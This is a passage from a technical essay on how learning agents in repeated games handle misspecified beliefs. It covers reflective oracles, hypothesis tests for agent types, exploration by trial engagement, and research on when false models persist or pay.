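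(value of the first action − value of the second + 1) / 2.

Values lie between 0 and 1, so this probability is above one half exactly when the first action is better. A program with the oracle can therefore compute a best response. The set contains everything such programs can do, so it includes Bayesian agents whose beliefs cover the whole set.

The two copies in Nachbar's game could now predict each other correctly. In a single round, each would choose each action half the time and earn 5 on average. This is still well below the 9 or 10 each would earn if they could agree to choose different actions.

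No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers without ever indicating how close they are. At step k, their program assigns probabilities to the answers to the first k questions, in multiples of 1/2^k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that the answers are consistent, and backtracks if it can't find consistent answers. For just ten questions, there are about 10^30 possible tables of answers, though the search does not have to visit them all.

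Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, and supplied the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In an infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this set converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The random answers make this possible even if the equilibrium requires the players to randomise.

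They also seem to explain why Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the set. Leike and colleagues note that non-random best responses exist but that programs typically cannot compute them, even with the oracle. The set therefore seems to lack the non-random versions that neutrality requires. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because Wyeth and colleagues consider only a countable set of games. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the resulting game has zero probability of belonging to any particular countable set.

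### When the truth is on the list but the agent never looks

Even a set this large does not guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example with two agents that play matching pennies without knowing it. The first, which wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest, although either could win every round by changing its behaviour.

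Neither agent changes its behaviour, because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior. It believes that if it did change, it would very probably never receive anything again. Winning a third of the time seems better than taking that risk. The truth has positive prior probability, but the agents never collect the evidence that would reveal it.

Leike and colleagues replace Bayesian best responses with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The agent therefore occasionally tries actions that look bad on average. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use this method, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches one. The agents still may not learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

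### Longer lists in practice

A designer cannot list every possible type of newcomer. Suppose a newcomer's helping rate can take ten values in each situation. If the newcomer reacts only to whether the incumbent engages or guards in the current round, there are two situations and 100 possible types. If it also reacts to what both did in the previous round, there are eight situations and 100 million types. With two previous rounds, there are 32 situations and 10^32 types.

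One entry in the set can stand for many types if it has adjustable parameters. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2019) give each type continuous parameters within fixed limits, such as how far a player can see. The agent estimates each type's parameters and, after each observation, chooses which types' estimates to update. In their experiments, updating the estimates for a single type each time could be enough for good performance.

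Suppose the incumbent replaces the two types in its model with a single type that helps at an unknown rate. It starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and it engages whenever it expects help at least half the time. With the steady newcomer, which helps in 60% of rounds, the incumbent eventually engages for good. But with the conditional newcomer, which helps in 85% of engaged rounds and 30% of guarded ones, it still ends up guarding forever in about 11% of runs. In those runs, a few early harms make the incumbent guard, and the newcomer then helps so rarely that the incumbent's estimate stays below half.

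The designer could let the incumbent estimate separate rates for engaged and guarded rounds, so that its hypotheses cover the conditional newcomer's true behaviour. But a myopic incumbent would then guard forever in about 18% of runs, more often than before. It stops engaging as soon as harms outnumber acts of help in engaged rounds, and nothing it observes while guarding can change its estimate for engaged rounds. With a single rate, a lucky run of help in guarded rounds could make it engage again, though for the wrong reason.

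An agent can also learn a new type during the interaction if its list includes a learning method, as Albrecht and colleagues suggested. Nachbar's argument about left and right shows that every such method has blind spots. Fictitious play, one of the oldest, relies on past frequencies, as the rock-paper-scissors robot did. Nachbar notes that two players who use it can fall into cycles that neither detects, though they are obvious to an outside observer.

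For agents that learn from a training population, designers can generate more varied partners automatically. They train a group of artificial players and reward each for behaving differently from the others, then train the agent with all of them. The variety they get depends on how they measure difference. If they compare only how often each player helps a partner that always engages, they may produce players that help 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, but none that retaliates.

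### A type that guarding cannot reveal

Now add a third type, the reciprocator, to the incumbent's original list:

| Type | Helps when engaged | Helps when guarded against | Average payoff from engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 95% | 95% | +0.90 |
| Adversary | 20% | 20% | −0.60 |
| Reciprocator | 90% | 20% | +0.80 |

Suppose the newcomer is a reciprocator and the incumbent starts by giving each type a probability of one third. Engaging is worth 0.37, so the incumbent engages. The newcomer has a 10% chance of harming it in this first round. If that happens, the incumbent's posterior becomes 5% for "ally", 84% for "adversary" and 11% for "reciprocator". Engaging now seems to be worth −0.37, so the incumbent guards.

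While the agent guards, the probability of "ally" usually falls toward zero, but "adversary" and "reciprocator" both predict help 20% of the time. Each observation therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the odds stay at 8 to 1 in favour of "adversary". The posterior for "reciprocator" settles at about 11%, and more guarded rounds would not change it. The 85%/30% type considered earlier would have slowly gained probability relative to "adversary" in guarded rounds, because its predicted rate of help is 30% rather than 20%.

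Once only these two types have any weight left, and "reciprocator" has probability c, engaging is worth

0.80c − 0.60(1 − c) = 1.4c − 0.60.

This is positive only if c is above about 43%, so a myopic incumbent at 11% never engages again unless it sees a lucky run of help before "ally" has faded, which happens less than 5% of the time. Even then, it would engage because it had mistaken the newcomer for an ally. The incumbent's list is no longer misspecified, but the incumbent has reached a self-confirming equilibrium in which it predicts guarded rounds perfectly.

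The larger list does give a patient incumbent a reason to run a trial of five engaged rounds, like the one described earlier. If the incumbent gives "reciprocator" a probability of 11%, the trial's expected gain covers its expected loss when at least 25 rounds remain afterwards. At a probability of only 1%, about 370 rounds would have to remain.

Thompson sampling would lead even a myopic incumbent to run such tests. If it drew a type from its current beliefs each round, it would engage in about one guarded round in nine. Two acts of help in these tests would raise the probability of "reciprocator" from 11% to 72%, and the incumbent would then engage in most rounds. With the original two types, it would soon stop testing, because every harm in a guarded round lowers the probability of "ally". If it started from even odds and received a harm in the first round, then after five typical guarded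 rounds its chance of engaging in the next would be less than 1 in 200,000.

With the longer list, the incumbent loses little by testing a real adversary. One harm during a test would lower the probability it assigns to "reciprocator" from 11% to about 1.5%, and the incumbent would then wait an average of about 65 rounds before testing again.

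## Can an agent notice that all its hypotheses are wrong, and what should it do then?

An incumbent can test whether a type predicts the newcomer's behavior as well as a true type would, even if it has no better type in mind. This test has to be separate from the posterior, which only compares the listed types with one another. The test would soon expose a false belief about the steady newcomer, but it works slowly or not at all if the newcomer reacts to guarding by behaving much as an adversary would.

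### Deciding when a fit is too poor

A type is plainly wrong if it gives zero probability to something the newcomer does, but this rarely happens with a type that allows for chance. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives an example in which an agent chooses among three actions for five rounds, and a hypothesis gives its actual choices probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20%, 60% and 20%. The probability of the whole sequence is about 1 in 2,000. This does not show that the hypothesis is wrong, because even the most likely sequence has a probability of only 5%, and in a long interaction every sequence is extremely unlikely.

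An agent could instead score how well a hypothesis matches the record and reject it if the score is too low. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argue that no single score reliably measures whether a hypothesis is correct, and that it is unclear where to set the threshold. Their test therefore combines several scores and uses simulation to find what scores a correct hypothesis would produce.

They use three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

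- The first divides the probability of each observed action by the probability of the type's most likely action. Under the adversary type, help scores 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and harm scores 1.
- The second compares the probability of the observed action with the probabilities of actions drawn from the type itself. Help scores 0.52 and harm scores 0.88.
- The third measures the overlap between the actual share of each action and the share the type predicts.

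In the running example, the adversary type's scores would approach these averages:

| Score for the adversary type | True adversary | Conditional newcomer while guarded against | Steady newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

To decide whether a score is too low, the incumbent follows five steps:

1. After each round, it draws an action at random from the type's prediction for that round, given what had really happened up to then. These actions form an artificial record as long as the real one.
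2. It subtracts the artificial record's score from the real record's score and averages the difference over the three scores and all rounds so far. The result is the test statistic.
3. It generates N more artificial records and calculates the same statistic for each, as if it were the real one. These values show how much the statistic varies when the type is correct.
4. It fits a curve to the N values.
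5. It divides the height of the curve at the real statistic by the height of the curve's peak. If the result is below a chosen level, which was 1% in the experiments, it rejects the type.

The curve is a skew-normal distribution,

f(x) = (2/ω) · φ((x − ξ)/ω) · Φ(β(x − ξ)/ω),

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ is its cumulative probability. The parameters ξ, ω and β set the curve's location, width and lopsidedness, and β = 0 gives an ordinary bell curve. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that the statistic's fluctuations eventually follow a bell curve, but early in an interaction they can lean heavily to one side. The agent therefore refits the curve as it plays.

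The ratio in the fifth step only approximates a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. On a bell curve, the height falls to 1% of the peak about 3.0 standard deviations from the centre, whereas a conventional two-sided test at the 1% level rejects beyond 2.6. Each test is therefore stricter than its nominal level, but an agent that repeats the test every round has many chances to raise a false alarm. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy discuss responding when the agent persistently rejects a hypothesis, and combining the result with other evidence.

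The choice of scores also limits which errors the test can find. A type that gives every action the same probability gets 1 on the first two scores whatever the partner does, so neither score can reject it. The rock-paper-scissors robot had a model of this kind, and the model's long-run frequencies, which determine the third score, were correct. A score for the order of moves, such as how often paper follows rock, would be more likely to catch the robot's mistake.

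### Random partners and partners that react

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tested the method with partners whose action probabilities changed at random from step to step, regardless of what the agent did. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one, and repeated them with 2, 10 and 20 available actions. Accuracy was the share of steps at which the test made the right decision. With 50 artificial records it was often close to 100%, and 100 records improved it little or not at all. With 10 records it still averaged 90%. One cycle of the test took less than 10 milliseconds, even when it included refitting the curve.

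Using the third score alone caused the main failure. Over time, all these random partners chose each action about equally often, so a wrong hypothesis matched the overall frequencies. Adding either of the other scores solved the problem, though combining the second and third took much more evidence when there were many actions.

The researchers then used partners that adapted to the agent's choices. They took the three type generators and 78 games from the study of priors described earlier, and ran ten interactions per game for each generator. The test still generally accepted correct hypotheses, but its accuracy with wrong ones was mixed, whichever scores it used.

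The cause was missing evidence. A decision tree, for example, has a branch for each sequence of the agent's past actions, and an agent that always behaves the same way sees only a few branches. If the hypothesis is wrong only about the other branches, no score can reveal the error. When the researchers made the agent act at random, accuracy rose significantly, especially for decision trees. Accuracy stayed relatively low for neural networks, partly because two different networks could have almost identical action probabilities.

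Missing an error of that last kind would do little harm. An unseen branch is more serious, because it could contain the partner's response to cooperation. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call their method passive and contrast it with the active exploration in earlier work by Carmel and Markovitch. They think active exploration requires a lot of computation and restricts the hypotheses to simple forms, such as deterministic finite state machines.

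### What a test can find while the incumbent guards

A simple version of the test shows the problem in the running example. Suppose the incumbent is certain that the newcomer is an adversary. It always guards and counts how often the newcomer helps. It rejects the adversary type if a true adversary would have less than a 1% chance of helping that often. The table gives the chance of rejection for three newcomers, including the reciprocator that behaves exactly like an adversary when the incumbent guards.

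| Newcomer | Helps when guarded against | Rejected after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Conditional | 30% | 11% | 45% | About 80% |
| Reciprocator | 20% | Below 1% | Below 1% | Below 1% |

The steady newcomer is easy to detect. Twenty rounds would usually be enough to reject the ally type too, since an ally would harm about once and this newcomer harms about eight times. The incumbent would then know that both of its types were wrong.

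With the conditional newcomer, the adversary type's log-likelihood falls behind that of the true model by only about 0.028 nats a round on average. Evidence of 20 to 1 against the adversary type requires a gap of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which takes roughly 107 rounds on average. This figure assumes that the incumbent compares the adversary type with the exact alternative, a type that helps 30% of the time. A test without a specified alternative generally takes longer. Over 107 guarded rounds, the incumbent would forgo about 75 in payoffs.

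Any rejection with the reciprocator would be a false alarm. It would be just as likely as with a real adversary, no matter how many guarded rounds the incumbent tested.

Engaged rounds are far more informative. If a newcomer helps 85% of the time when engaged, each engaged round gives 0.98 nats of evidence against the adversary type, so it takes only three or four rounds for the evidence to reach 20 to 1. With the reciprocator, which helps 90% of the time, it takes about three.

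The incumbent would have to test the engaged rounds separately. Suppose the reciprocator has helped in 20 of 100 guarded rounds and then helps in five engaged rounds in a row. It has now helped in 25 of 105 rounds, close to the 21 that the adversary type predicts. But the probability that an adversary would help in all five engaged rounds is only 1 in 3,125. A test on the full record would mix the two kinds of round, because Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's scores use only the partner's actions and the type's predictions, and the adversary type makes the same prediction for both kinds.

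### Replacing a hypothesis that fails

In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003), players have no prior knowledge of their opponents' strategies or payoffs. Each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent, plays a nearly optimal response to it and frequently tests it against the opponent's recent actions. If the hypothesis fails, the player adopts another. Foster and Young prove that, at least 1 − ε of the time, the players' strategies from that point on form an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game. Young's 2002 working paper of the same title adds that players whose best responses depend on the opponent's behaviour learn to predict it to within ε.

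Foster and Young had earlier proved that some rational players never learn to predict each other. Their theorem does not apply here because it assumes that players optimise exactly. Here players need only come close to the best response, so they can randomise between options of nearly equal value.

An approximate equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and each can correctly predict what the other does. The simplest version of Foster and Young's method considers only hypotheses in which the opponent's action frequencies do not depend on the history. An incumbent using this version against the conditional newcomer could replace "helps 20% of the time" with "helps 30% of the time", find that the new hypothesis passes every later test, and continue to guard.

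*Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) adds exploration, meaning that players sometimes draw new beliefs even when their old ones have passed the test. They do this more often when they are earning little. A guarding incumbent, which earns nothing, would therefore reconsider its beliefs more often than one cooperating successfully.

Other methods build a new model instead of choosing an existing one. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) presents BPR+, an agent for opponents that switch between fixed strategies. BPR+ stores the distribution of rewards that each of its policies would earn against each strategy it knows. For each known strategy, it averages the probability of the rewards it received over the last n rounds. If the average is below a threshold ρ for every strategy,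 it concludes that the opponent is using an unknown one. It then explores, for example with random actions, counts the opponent's responses in each situation and works out a new policy, which it keeps for later use.

In one experiment, with n = 7 and ρ = 0.8, BPR+ initially had no model of Bully, a strategy that always defects. The opponent switched to Bully at round 100, and BPR+ had learned how to respond by about round 160. When the opponent returned to Bully at round 300, BPR+ took about three rounds to choose the right policy.

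BPR+ would need changes before it could help the incumbent. A threshold of 0.8 suits the deterministic strategies in the experiments but is too high for partners that act partly at random. Even a correct adversary type would assign the newcomer's actions an average probability of only 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so BPR+ would treat a real adversary as unknown.

A second problem is that the experiments used rewards as the evidence. In the running example, guarding gives a reward of zero whatever the newcomer does, and every type predicts this correctly. An incumbent that checked only its rewards would therefore never detect an error while it guarded. *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* extends BPR+ with neural networks and infers the other agent's policy from its behaviour as well as from rewards. This would let the incumbent use the acts of help it sees, but it would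 still not distinguish a reciprocator from an adversary.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that two related methods, MDP-CL and DriftER, assume that the opponent keeps to one strategy while they learn a model of it. BPR+ makes the same assumption. The conditional newcomer satisfies this assumption because its rule never changes. But if the model left out the incumbent's own actions, the newcomer would seem to change strategy whenever the incumbent switched between engaging and guarding.

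### Falling back on a guaranteed payoff

An incumbent that rejects all its types may have no better model available. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that it could use a default such as the maximin strategy, which maximizes its worst-case payoff. Powers and Shoham (2005) include a similar guarantee in their criteria for learning algorithms. An algorithm's average payoff should approach that of a best response against a chosen class of opponents, and at least the maximin payoff against all others. Against copies of itself, its average payoff should be close to optimal.

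In the running example, the worst payoff is −1 from engaging and 0 from guarding, so the maximin strategy is to guard. An incumbent that has been guarding because it believes the newcomer is an adversary would reject this belief after the test but keep guarding. As long as it used this fallback, the conditional newcomer would still help only 30% of the time, and the incumbent would collect more of the evidence that first misled it.

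Guarding forever meets Powers and Shoham's second criterion because the incumbent receives its guaranteed payoff of zero, even though it forgoes 0.70 a round. If the designer puts conditional newcomers in the chosen class, the first criterion applies, and an incumbent that only guards fails it. To meet it, the incumbent would have to engage for long enough to discover that engaging gives a higher payoff.

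Falling back makes more sense with the steady newcomer. The incumbent can see during guarded rounds that the newcomer helps about 60% of the time, so it can guard while it builds a new model and then engage.

Crandall and Goodrich (2008) say in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* that a robust algorithm needs both security, so that antagonistic agents can't exploit it, and efficiency, so that it finds nearly the best joint outcomes with agents inclined to cooperate. If the incumbent falls back permanently, it has security but no efficiency.

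### Reserved probability and weaker updates

The incumbent could also set aside some probability for an unlisted type from the start. To apply Bayes' rule, it must specify what this type predicts, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose the incumbent is 98% sure of "adversary" and gives the other 2% to "something else", which it expects to help half the time. With the steady newcomer, "something else" gains 0.36 nats a round on "adversary" and overtakes it after about 11 rounds. With the conditional newcomer, "something else" loses 0.05 nats a round while the incumbent guards, because the newcomer then helps 30% of the time, which is closer to the 20% expected of an adversary than to 50%. The reserved probability disappears even though the newcomer is of an unlisted type.

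If "something else" can have any helping rate, with all rates equally likely at first, it adapts to the data and would overtake "adversary" after about 230 typical guarded rounds. By then the incumbent would expect help 30% of the time, so guarding would still look like the right choice. Either the reserved type has to allow for a newcomer that reacts to how the incumbent treats it, or the incumbent has to treat the success of "something else" as a reason to experiment.

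BPR+ protects the strategies it already knows by keeping the probability of each above zero. If the incumbent with the original two types never let the probability of either fall below 1%, three acts of help in a row would be enough to make it engage again, however long it had been guarding. Such a run would take an average of about 50 guarded rounds with the conditional newcomer, so the incumbent's distrust would no longer be permanent, and about 155 with a true adversary, so mistaken engagements would be rare. The same floor would limit its trust, because two harms in a row would always make it guard again.

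Weakening the updates helps mainly before the incumbent starts to guard. If the incumbent raises each likelihood to the power of one half and begins 90% sure of "ally", a harm in the first round lowers its belief to 69% instead of 36%, and it continues to engage. But once it guards, the conditional newcomer's behaviour still favours "adversary". Weaker updates also reduce the effects of earlier harms and later acts of help by the same factor, so an incumbent that started from even odds would need just as many acts of help as before to recover its trust.

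*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, which Peter Grünwald co-wrote, proposes using the data to choose how much to weaken the updates, based on how well posteriors with different weights would have predicted those data. This helps if a wrong model predicts badly. But the adversary type predicts a guarded reciprocator perfectly, so there would be no evidence for weakening the updates.

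### Trial engagement

The incumbent's remaining option is to engage deliberately, as an experiment, even though its beliefs favour guarding. It should not wait for a failed test first, because the reciprocator would cause one only by chance.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence. Their agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds against an opponent that used Bully for the first half and tit-for-tat for the second. The best response to Bully is to defect, and tit-for-tat also defects against a player who always defects. An agent that has learned to defect therefore sees no difference after the switch. The researchers call this effect shadowing.

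An agent that knew about the switch earned an average of 2.0 points a round, by defecting in the first half and cooperating in the second. BPR+ without continued exploration earned 0.99, although it had a correct model of tit-for-tat. When it kept trying other actions, and did so more often while its rewards were low, it earned 1.67. Against the five other switching opponents, this exploration lowered its earnings by at most 0.05 points a round.

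These results support running trials, but the conditions were favourable. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after a single cooperative move, whereas a newcomer that holds a grudge or forms its own beliefs might need many. Bully also does not try to exploit the agent's experiments.

A simple rule can limit what a real adversary gains from a trial. The incumbent engages until the harms it has received since the trial began outnumber the acts of help by two, and then guards again. This rule overrides the posterior, which could take dozens of rounds to recover. Against a true adversary, the trial lasts 3.3 rounds on average and lowers the incumbent's payoff by 2. The chance that the trial ever ends is only about 3% with the conditional newcomer and about 1% with the reciprocator. In all other runs with these two, the incumbent cooperates for as long as the interaction lasts.

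The incumbent never loses more than 2 in total, even if the adversary knows the rule. An adversary could help ten times to win trust and then harm twelve times before the incumbent guarded again, but the incumbent would still have lost only 2. Averaged over a long interaction, this loss is close to zero per round, so the rule also satisfies Powers and Shoham's requirement of a guaranteed payoff. The incumbent could repeat the trial after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, in case it had been unlucky or the newcomer had changed, and lose at most 10 over all five trials.

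With 1,000 rounds left, a single trial is worth running if there is more than about a 0.3% chance that the newcomer is the conditional kind rather than a true adversary. If the incumbent instead responded to a rejection with 50 rounds of random actions, it would lose an average of 15 against a true adversary.

The limit on losses depends on the incumbent recognising a newcomer it has already tried. If an adversary could return under a new name whenever a trial ended, it could take up to 2 from the incumbent each time. The incumbent would then have to ration trials across all newcomers, including cooperative ones.

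The limit also depends on harms being small. If one harm could ruin the incumbent, it could not safely test the newcomer, and guarding could be right even if the newcomer would probably cooperate. If the incumbent can choose how much to risk, it could start with low stakes and raise them gradually. But an adversary might behave well until the stakes were high, and a newcomer that responds only to full engagement might never show that it would reciprocate.

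## Do agents with wrong models abandon them or lose out to others?

A designer has to build tests and trials like these into the incumbent, but false hypotheses might also disappear without them. An agent may adopt a rival model that fits its experience better, or it may earn less than agents with other models, who gradually replace it. Esponda and Pouzo name two questions that economists are only beginning to answer: which wrong models persist, and how an agent should make decisions if it knows its model may be wrong.

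In this literature, a model is a set of hypotheses, usually with a prior. The incumbent's model consists of the ally type, the adversary type and its initial probability for each. None of the papers below studies partners of this kind, so what follows about the guarding incumbent is an inference from their results.

### Switching to a model that fits better

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that uses one model at a time and can switch to a rival. After each round, the agent calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of its whole record under the rival divided by the probability under its initial model. Each probability is an average over the model's types, weighted by their priors. The agent switches to the rival if the Bayes factor rises above a threshold α > 1, and switches back if it later falls below 1/α. Ba cites a recommendation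 from statistics to treat a factor of 20 as strong evidence.

In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. His average sales are (effort + talent) × demand, and effort a costs him a(a + 0.5). His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. Suppose he is sure that his talent is 2. At an effort of 1 he sells 4 on average, which he can explain only if demand is 4/3. Effort no longer seems worth its cost, so he stops making any. His average sales fall to 2, and he concludes that demand is 1. His model now predicts his sales perfectly, so a correct rival model cannot predict them better.

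If he is instead sure that his talent is 0, he concludes from an effort of 1 that demand is 4, so an effort of 2 looks best. From an effort of 2 he concludes that demand is 3, so an effort of 1 looks best. He keeps alternating, and no single level of demand explains his sales at both levels of effort. The evidence for the correct rival model therefore grows without limit, and he eventually abandons his low opinion of his talent.

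Ba proves that an agent has a positive chance of eventually keeping a wrong model forever, against any rival model including the true one, if the wrong model meets two conditions. First, it must have a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only this model has some chance of settling into for good. Second, its prior must give the types that support this equilibrium a total probability above 1/α. A model that fails the first condition is vulnerable even to very similar rivals, because moving all its predictions a little towards the truth improves the fit, and a higher switching threshold only delays the switch.

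### What switching does for the guarding incumbent

Suppose an incumbent starts nearly certain that the conditional newcomer is an adversary, and so guards against it. The incumbent expects help in 20% of rounds and receives it in 30%, so its model fails Ba's first condition. A rival model whose adversary helps 21% of the time would gain about 0.006 nats a round and reach odds of 20 to 1 after about 510 rounds. The true model would reach 20 to 1 in about 107 rounds, as before, and 1,000 to 1 in about 245. After switching to the true model, the incumbent would engage.

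This good result depends on which rival model the incumbent can switch to. A model whose only type helps 30% of the time, however the incumbent behaves, would displace the original just as quickly, but the incumbent would keep guarding. This new model also meets both of Ba's conditions. If the true model later became available as a rival, the Bayes factor between the two models would stay at 1 for as long as the incumbent guarded.

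With the reciprocator, which helps in 90% of engaged rounds and 20% of guarded ones, the original model is already safe from replacement. Suppose the incumbent starts from even odds and has a threshold of 20 for switching to the true model. It engages, and the reciprocator harms it in the first round. The true model gave this harm a probability of 10%, while the incumbent's model gave it 42.5%, so the evidence counts against the true model. The incumbent then guards. Because the adversary type and the true model make the same predictions about guarded rounds, the Bayes factor settles at about 0.25, far below the threshold.

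If the first rounds go well and the incumbent keeps engaging, it can observe that the reciprocator helps slightly less often than an ally would. After about 110 engaged rounds, the Bayes factor passes 20 and the incumbent replaces "ally" with the correct model. It continues to engage, so its mistake was harmless, unlike the one it would have kept in the other case.

Lowering the threshold can lead an agent to drop a correct model for a false one. Ba shows that this can happen when the false model is simple, because a correct model with many types spreads its prior more thinly. Suppose the incumbent's model gives a third each to the ally, the adversary and the reciprocator, while its rival contains only the adversary. A harm in the first engaged round has a probability of 32% under the correct model and 80% under the rival, for a Bayes factor of 2.5 in the rival's favor. An incumbent with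 a threshold of 2 would drop the correct model and almost certainly guard forever. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, an earlier version of Ba's paper, finds that if an agent considers enough rivals at once, one of them may fit the chance variation so well that even the true model fails to survive.

The earlier version also contains a close parallel to guarding. Very pessimistic investors keep their money somewhere safe instead of in the stock market, so they never see anything that contradicts their pessimism. Very optimistic investors trade and gradually learn what the market is really like.

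### Data that the model treats as irrelevant

Ba's agent remembers everything, but a real agent may not store information that seems useless. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein study this in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*. As Ba describes their work, the agent has a correct alternative model available but pays attention only to data that its current model treats as relevant to its decisions. A wrong model survives unless the data the agent notices make it implausible compared with the correct one.

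This could protect the incumbent's mistake about the steady newcomer, which is otherwise the easiest to correct. If the incumbent remembered every round, the true model would pass a threshold of 20 after about eight typical rounds. But the incumbent needs only its current belief to choose between engaging and guarding, so it can forget how many rounds it has played and how often the newcomer helped. Fifty rounds with the steady newcomer typically leave odds of 6,000 to 1 in favour of "adversary". A true adversary produces similar odds in four or five rounds, so an incumbent that kept only the odds could not tell the two histories apart.

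If newcomers react to the incumbent's conduct, the incumbent might also forget which rounds it engaged in, because both types of newcomer in its model behave the same whether or not it engages. If someone then suggested after a successful trial that newcomers reciprocate, the incumbent would no longer have the record that supported the suggestion. This application goes further than the original theory, in which the data do not depend on the agent's actions. A designer could easily prevent both problems by storing the incumbent's action and the newcomer's response in every round, whether or not the current model uses them.

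### Competition between agents with different models

An agent that never changes its mind may still lose out to others. In *Which Misspecifications Persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani study a large population in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, where a small share of agents adopt a model that adds new hypotheses to the old ones. They learn from data that earlier agents produced, and a model spreads if it leads to actions that earn more.

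According to Ba, an equilibrium can resist a new model that fits the data better if that model leads to worse actions. Suppose many incumbents believe newcomers are adversaries and guard against them, though the newcomers help in 45% of rounds. Some incumbents add to their model a type that helps in 55% of rounds. This type fits much better than the adversary type, with a divergence of 0.020 against 0.159, but the incumbents who adopt it engage with newcomers and lose 0.10 a round. The false belief that newcomers are adversaries survives because incumbents who hold it keep guarding, which is the right action.

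The label is more vulnerable if the newcomers are conditional. Incumbents that add the newcomers' true type to their model find that it fits the old record of guarded rounds slightly better. They therefore engage, earn 0.70 a round and spread.

With reciprocators, the guarding equilibrium is self-confirming, so it survives every such enlargement. Competition could still remove the mistake if some incumbents were unable to believe in the adversary type. An incumbent whose list contained only the ally type would always engage, earning 0.80 a round with reciprocators and losing 0.60 a round with true adversaries. It would therefore do better than a guarding incumbent if more than about 43% of newcomers were reciprocators. Its model would still be wrong, but it would see how reciprocators respond to engagement, which a guarding incumbent does not.

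### How a false belief can pay

In these examples a false belief does no better than the truth. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) shows that it can do better when other agents respond to it. Agents from two groups with different models meet in random pairs to play a game, and each can see which group its opponent belongs to. Each agent adopts the hypotheses in its model that best fit its own experience across all its matches, and chooses the action that seems best against each group. He and Libgober then compare the groups' actual payoffs. An established model is evolutionarily stable against a new one if its holders earn at least as much as the newcomers whenever the newcomers' share is small enough.

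One of their examples is a market with two firms. The following figures fit their formulas. The price is 12 minus total output, apart from random variation, and production costs nothing. A firm that understands this produces half the difference between 12 and the other firm's output. Two such firms each produce 4, sell at a price of 4 and earn 16.

Now suppose one firm is certain that each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, and estimates everything else about demand from the prices it sees. When both firms produce 4, the mistaken firm infers from the price of 4 that the price would be 8 if nobody produced anything. Given that belief, its best output is 6. The other firm recognises what kind of competitor it faces and cuts its own output to 3. The price falls to 3, and the mistaken firm lowers its estimate from 8 to 7.5, but its best output is still 6.

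| | Two correct firms | Mistaken firm against correct firm |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 and 4 | 6 and 3 |
| Price | 4 | 3 |
| Profit | 16 and 16 | 18 and 9 |

The mistaken firm earns 18, more than correct firms earn when they compete with each other. It also predicts the average price exactly, so nothing it sees reveals the error. The false belief works as a commitment, because the correct firm knows the mistaken firm will not reduce its output and so reduces its own.

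If the other firm's output were fixed at 4, the same false belief would lower the mistaken firm's profit. The firm would settle at an output of about 5.33 and earn 14.2, whereas the best output, 4, would earn 16. In a fixed environment, a lone agent with a false belief cannot do better than one that knows what each action really yields, because the latter already picks the best action. The advantage also disappears if opponents cannot recognise who holds the false belief. When such unrecognised firms are rare, firms with correct beliefs keep producing 4 against everyone.

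Players with a false belief can also do badly when they are rare and well when they are common. In another of He and Libgober's examples, each of two players invests 1 or 2. Productivity is on average the sum of their investments, and each player receives its own investment times productivity, minus a cost of 5.5 if it invests 2. Two low investors each earn 2, and two high investors each earn 2.5. If the players choose differently, the low investor earns 3 and the high investor earns 0.5, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

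Some players wrongly believe that productivity is b times total investment, minus 6, and they estimate b from what they observe. Productivity actually equals total investment, so they overestimate b to make up for the 6 they subtract. If these players are rare, they mostly meet players with the correct model, who always invest 1. They then estimate b at 3, which makes investing 2 seem worthwhile, and they earn 0.5. If they are common, they mostly meet each other, and when both invest 2, they estimate b at 2.5. At that estimate, investing 2 seems worthwhile only against someone else who invests 2, so they invest 2 with each other and earn 2.5, but invest 1 against players with the correct model, who earn only 2.

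### Whether false distrust can pay

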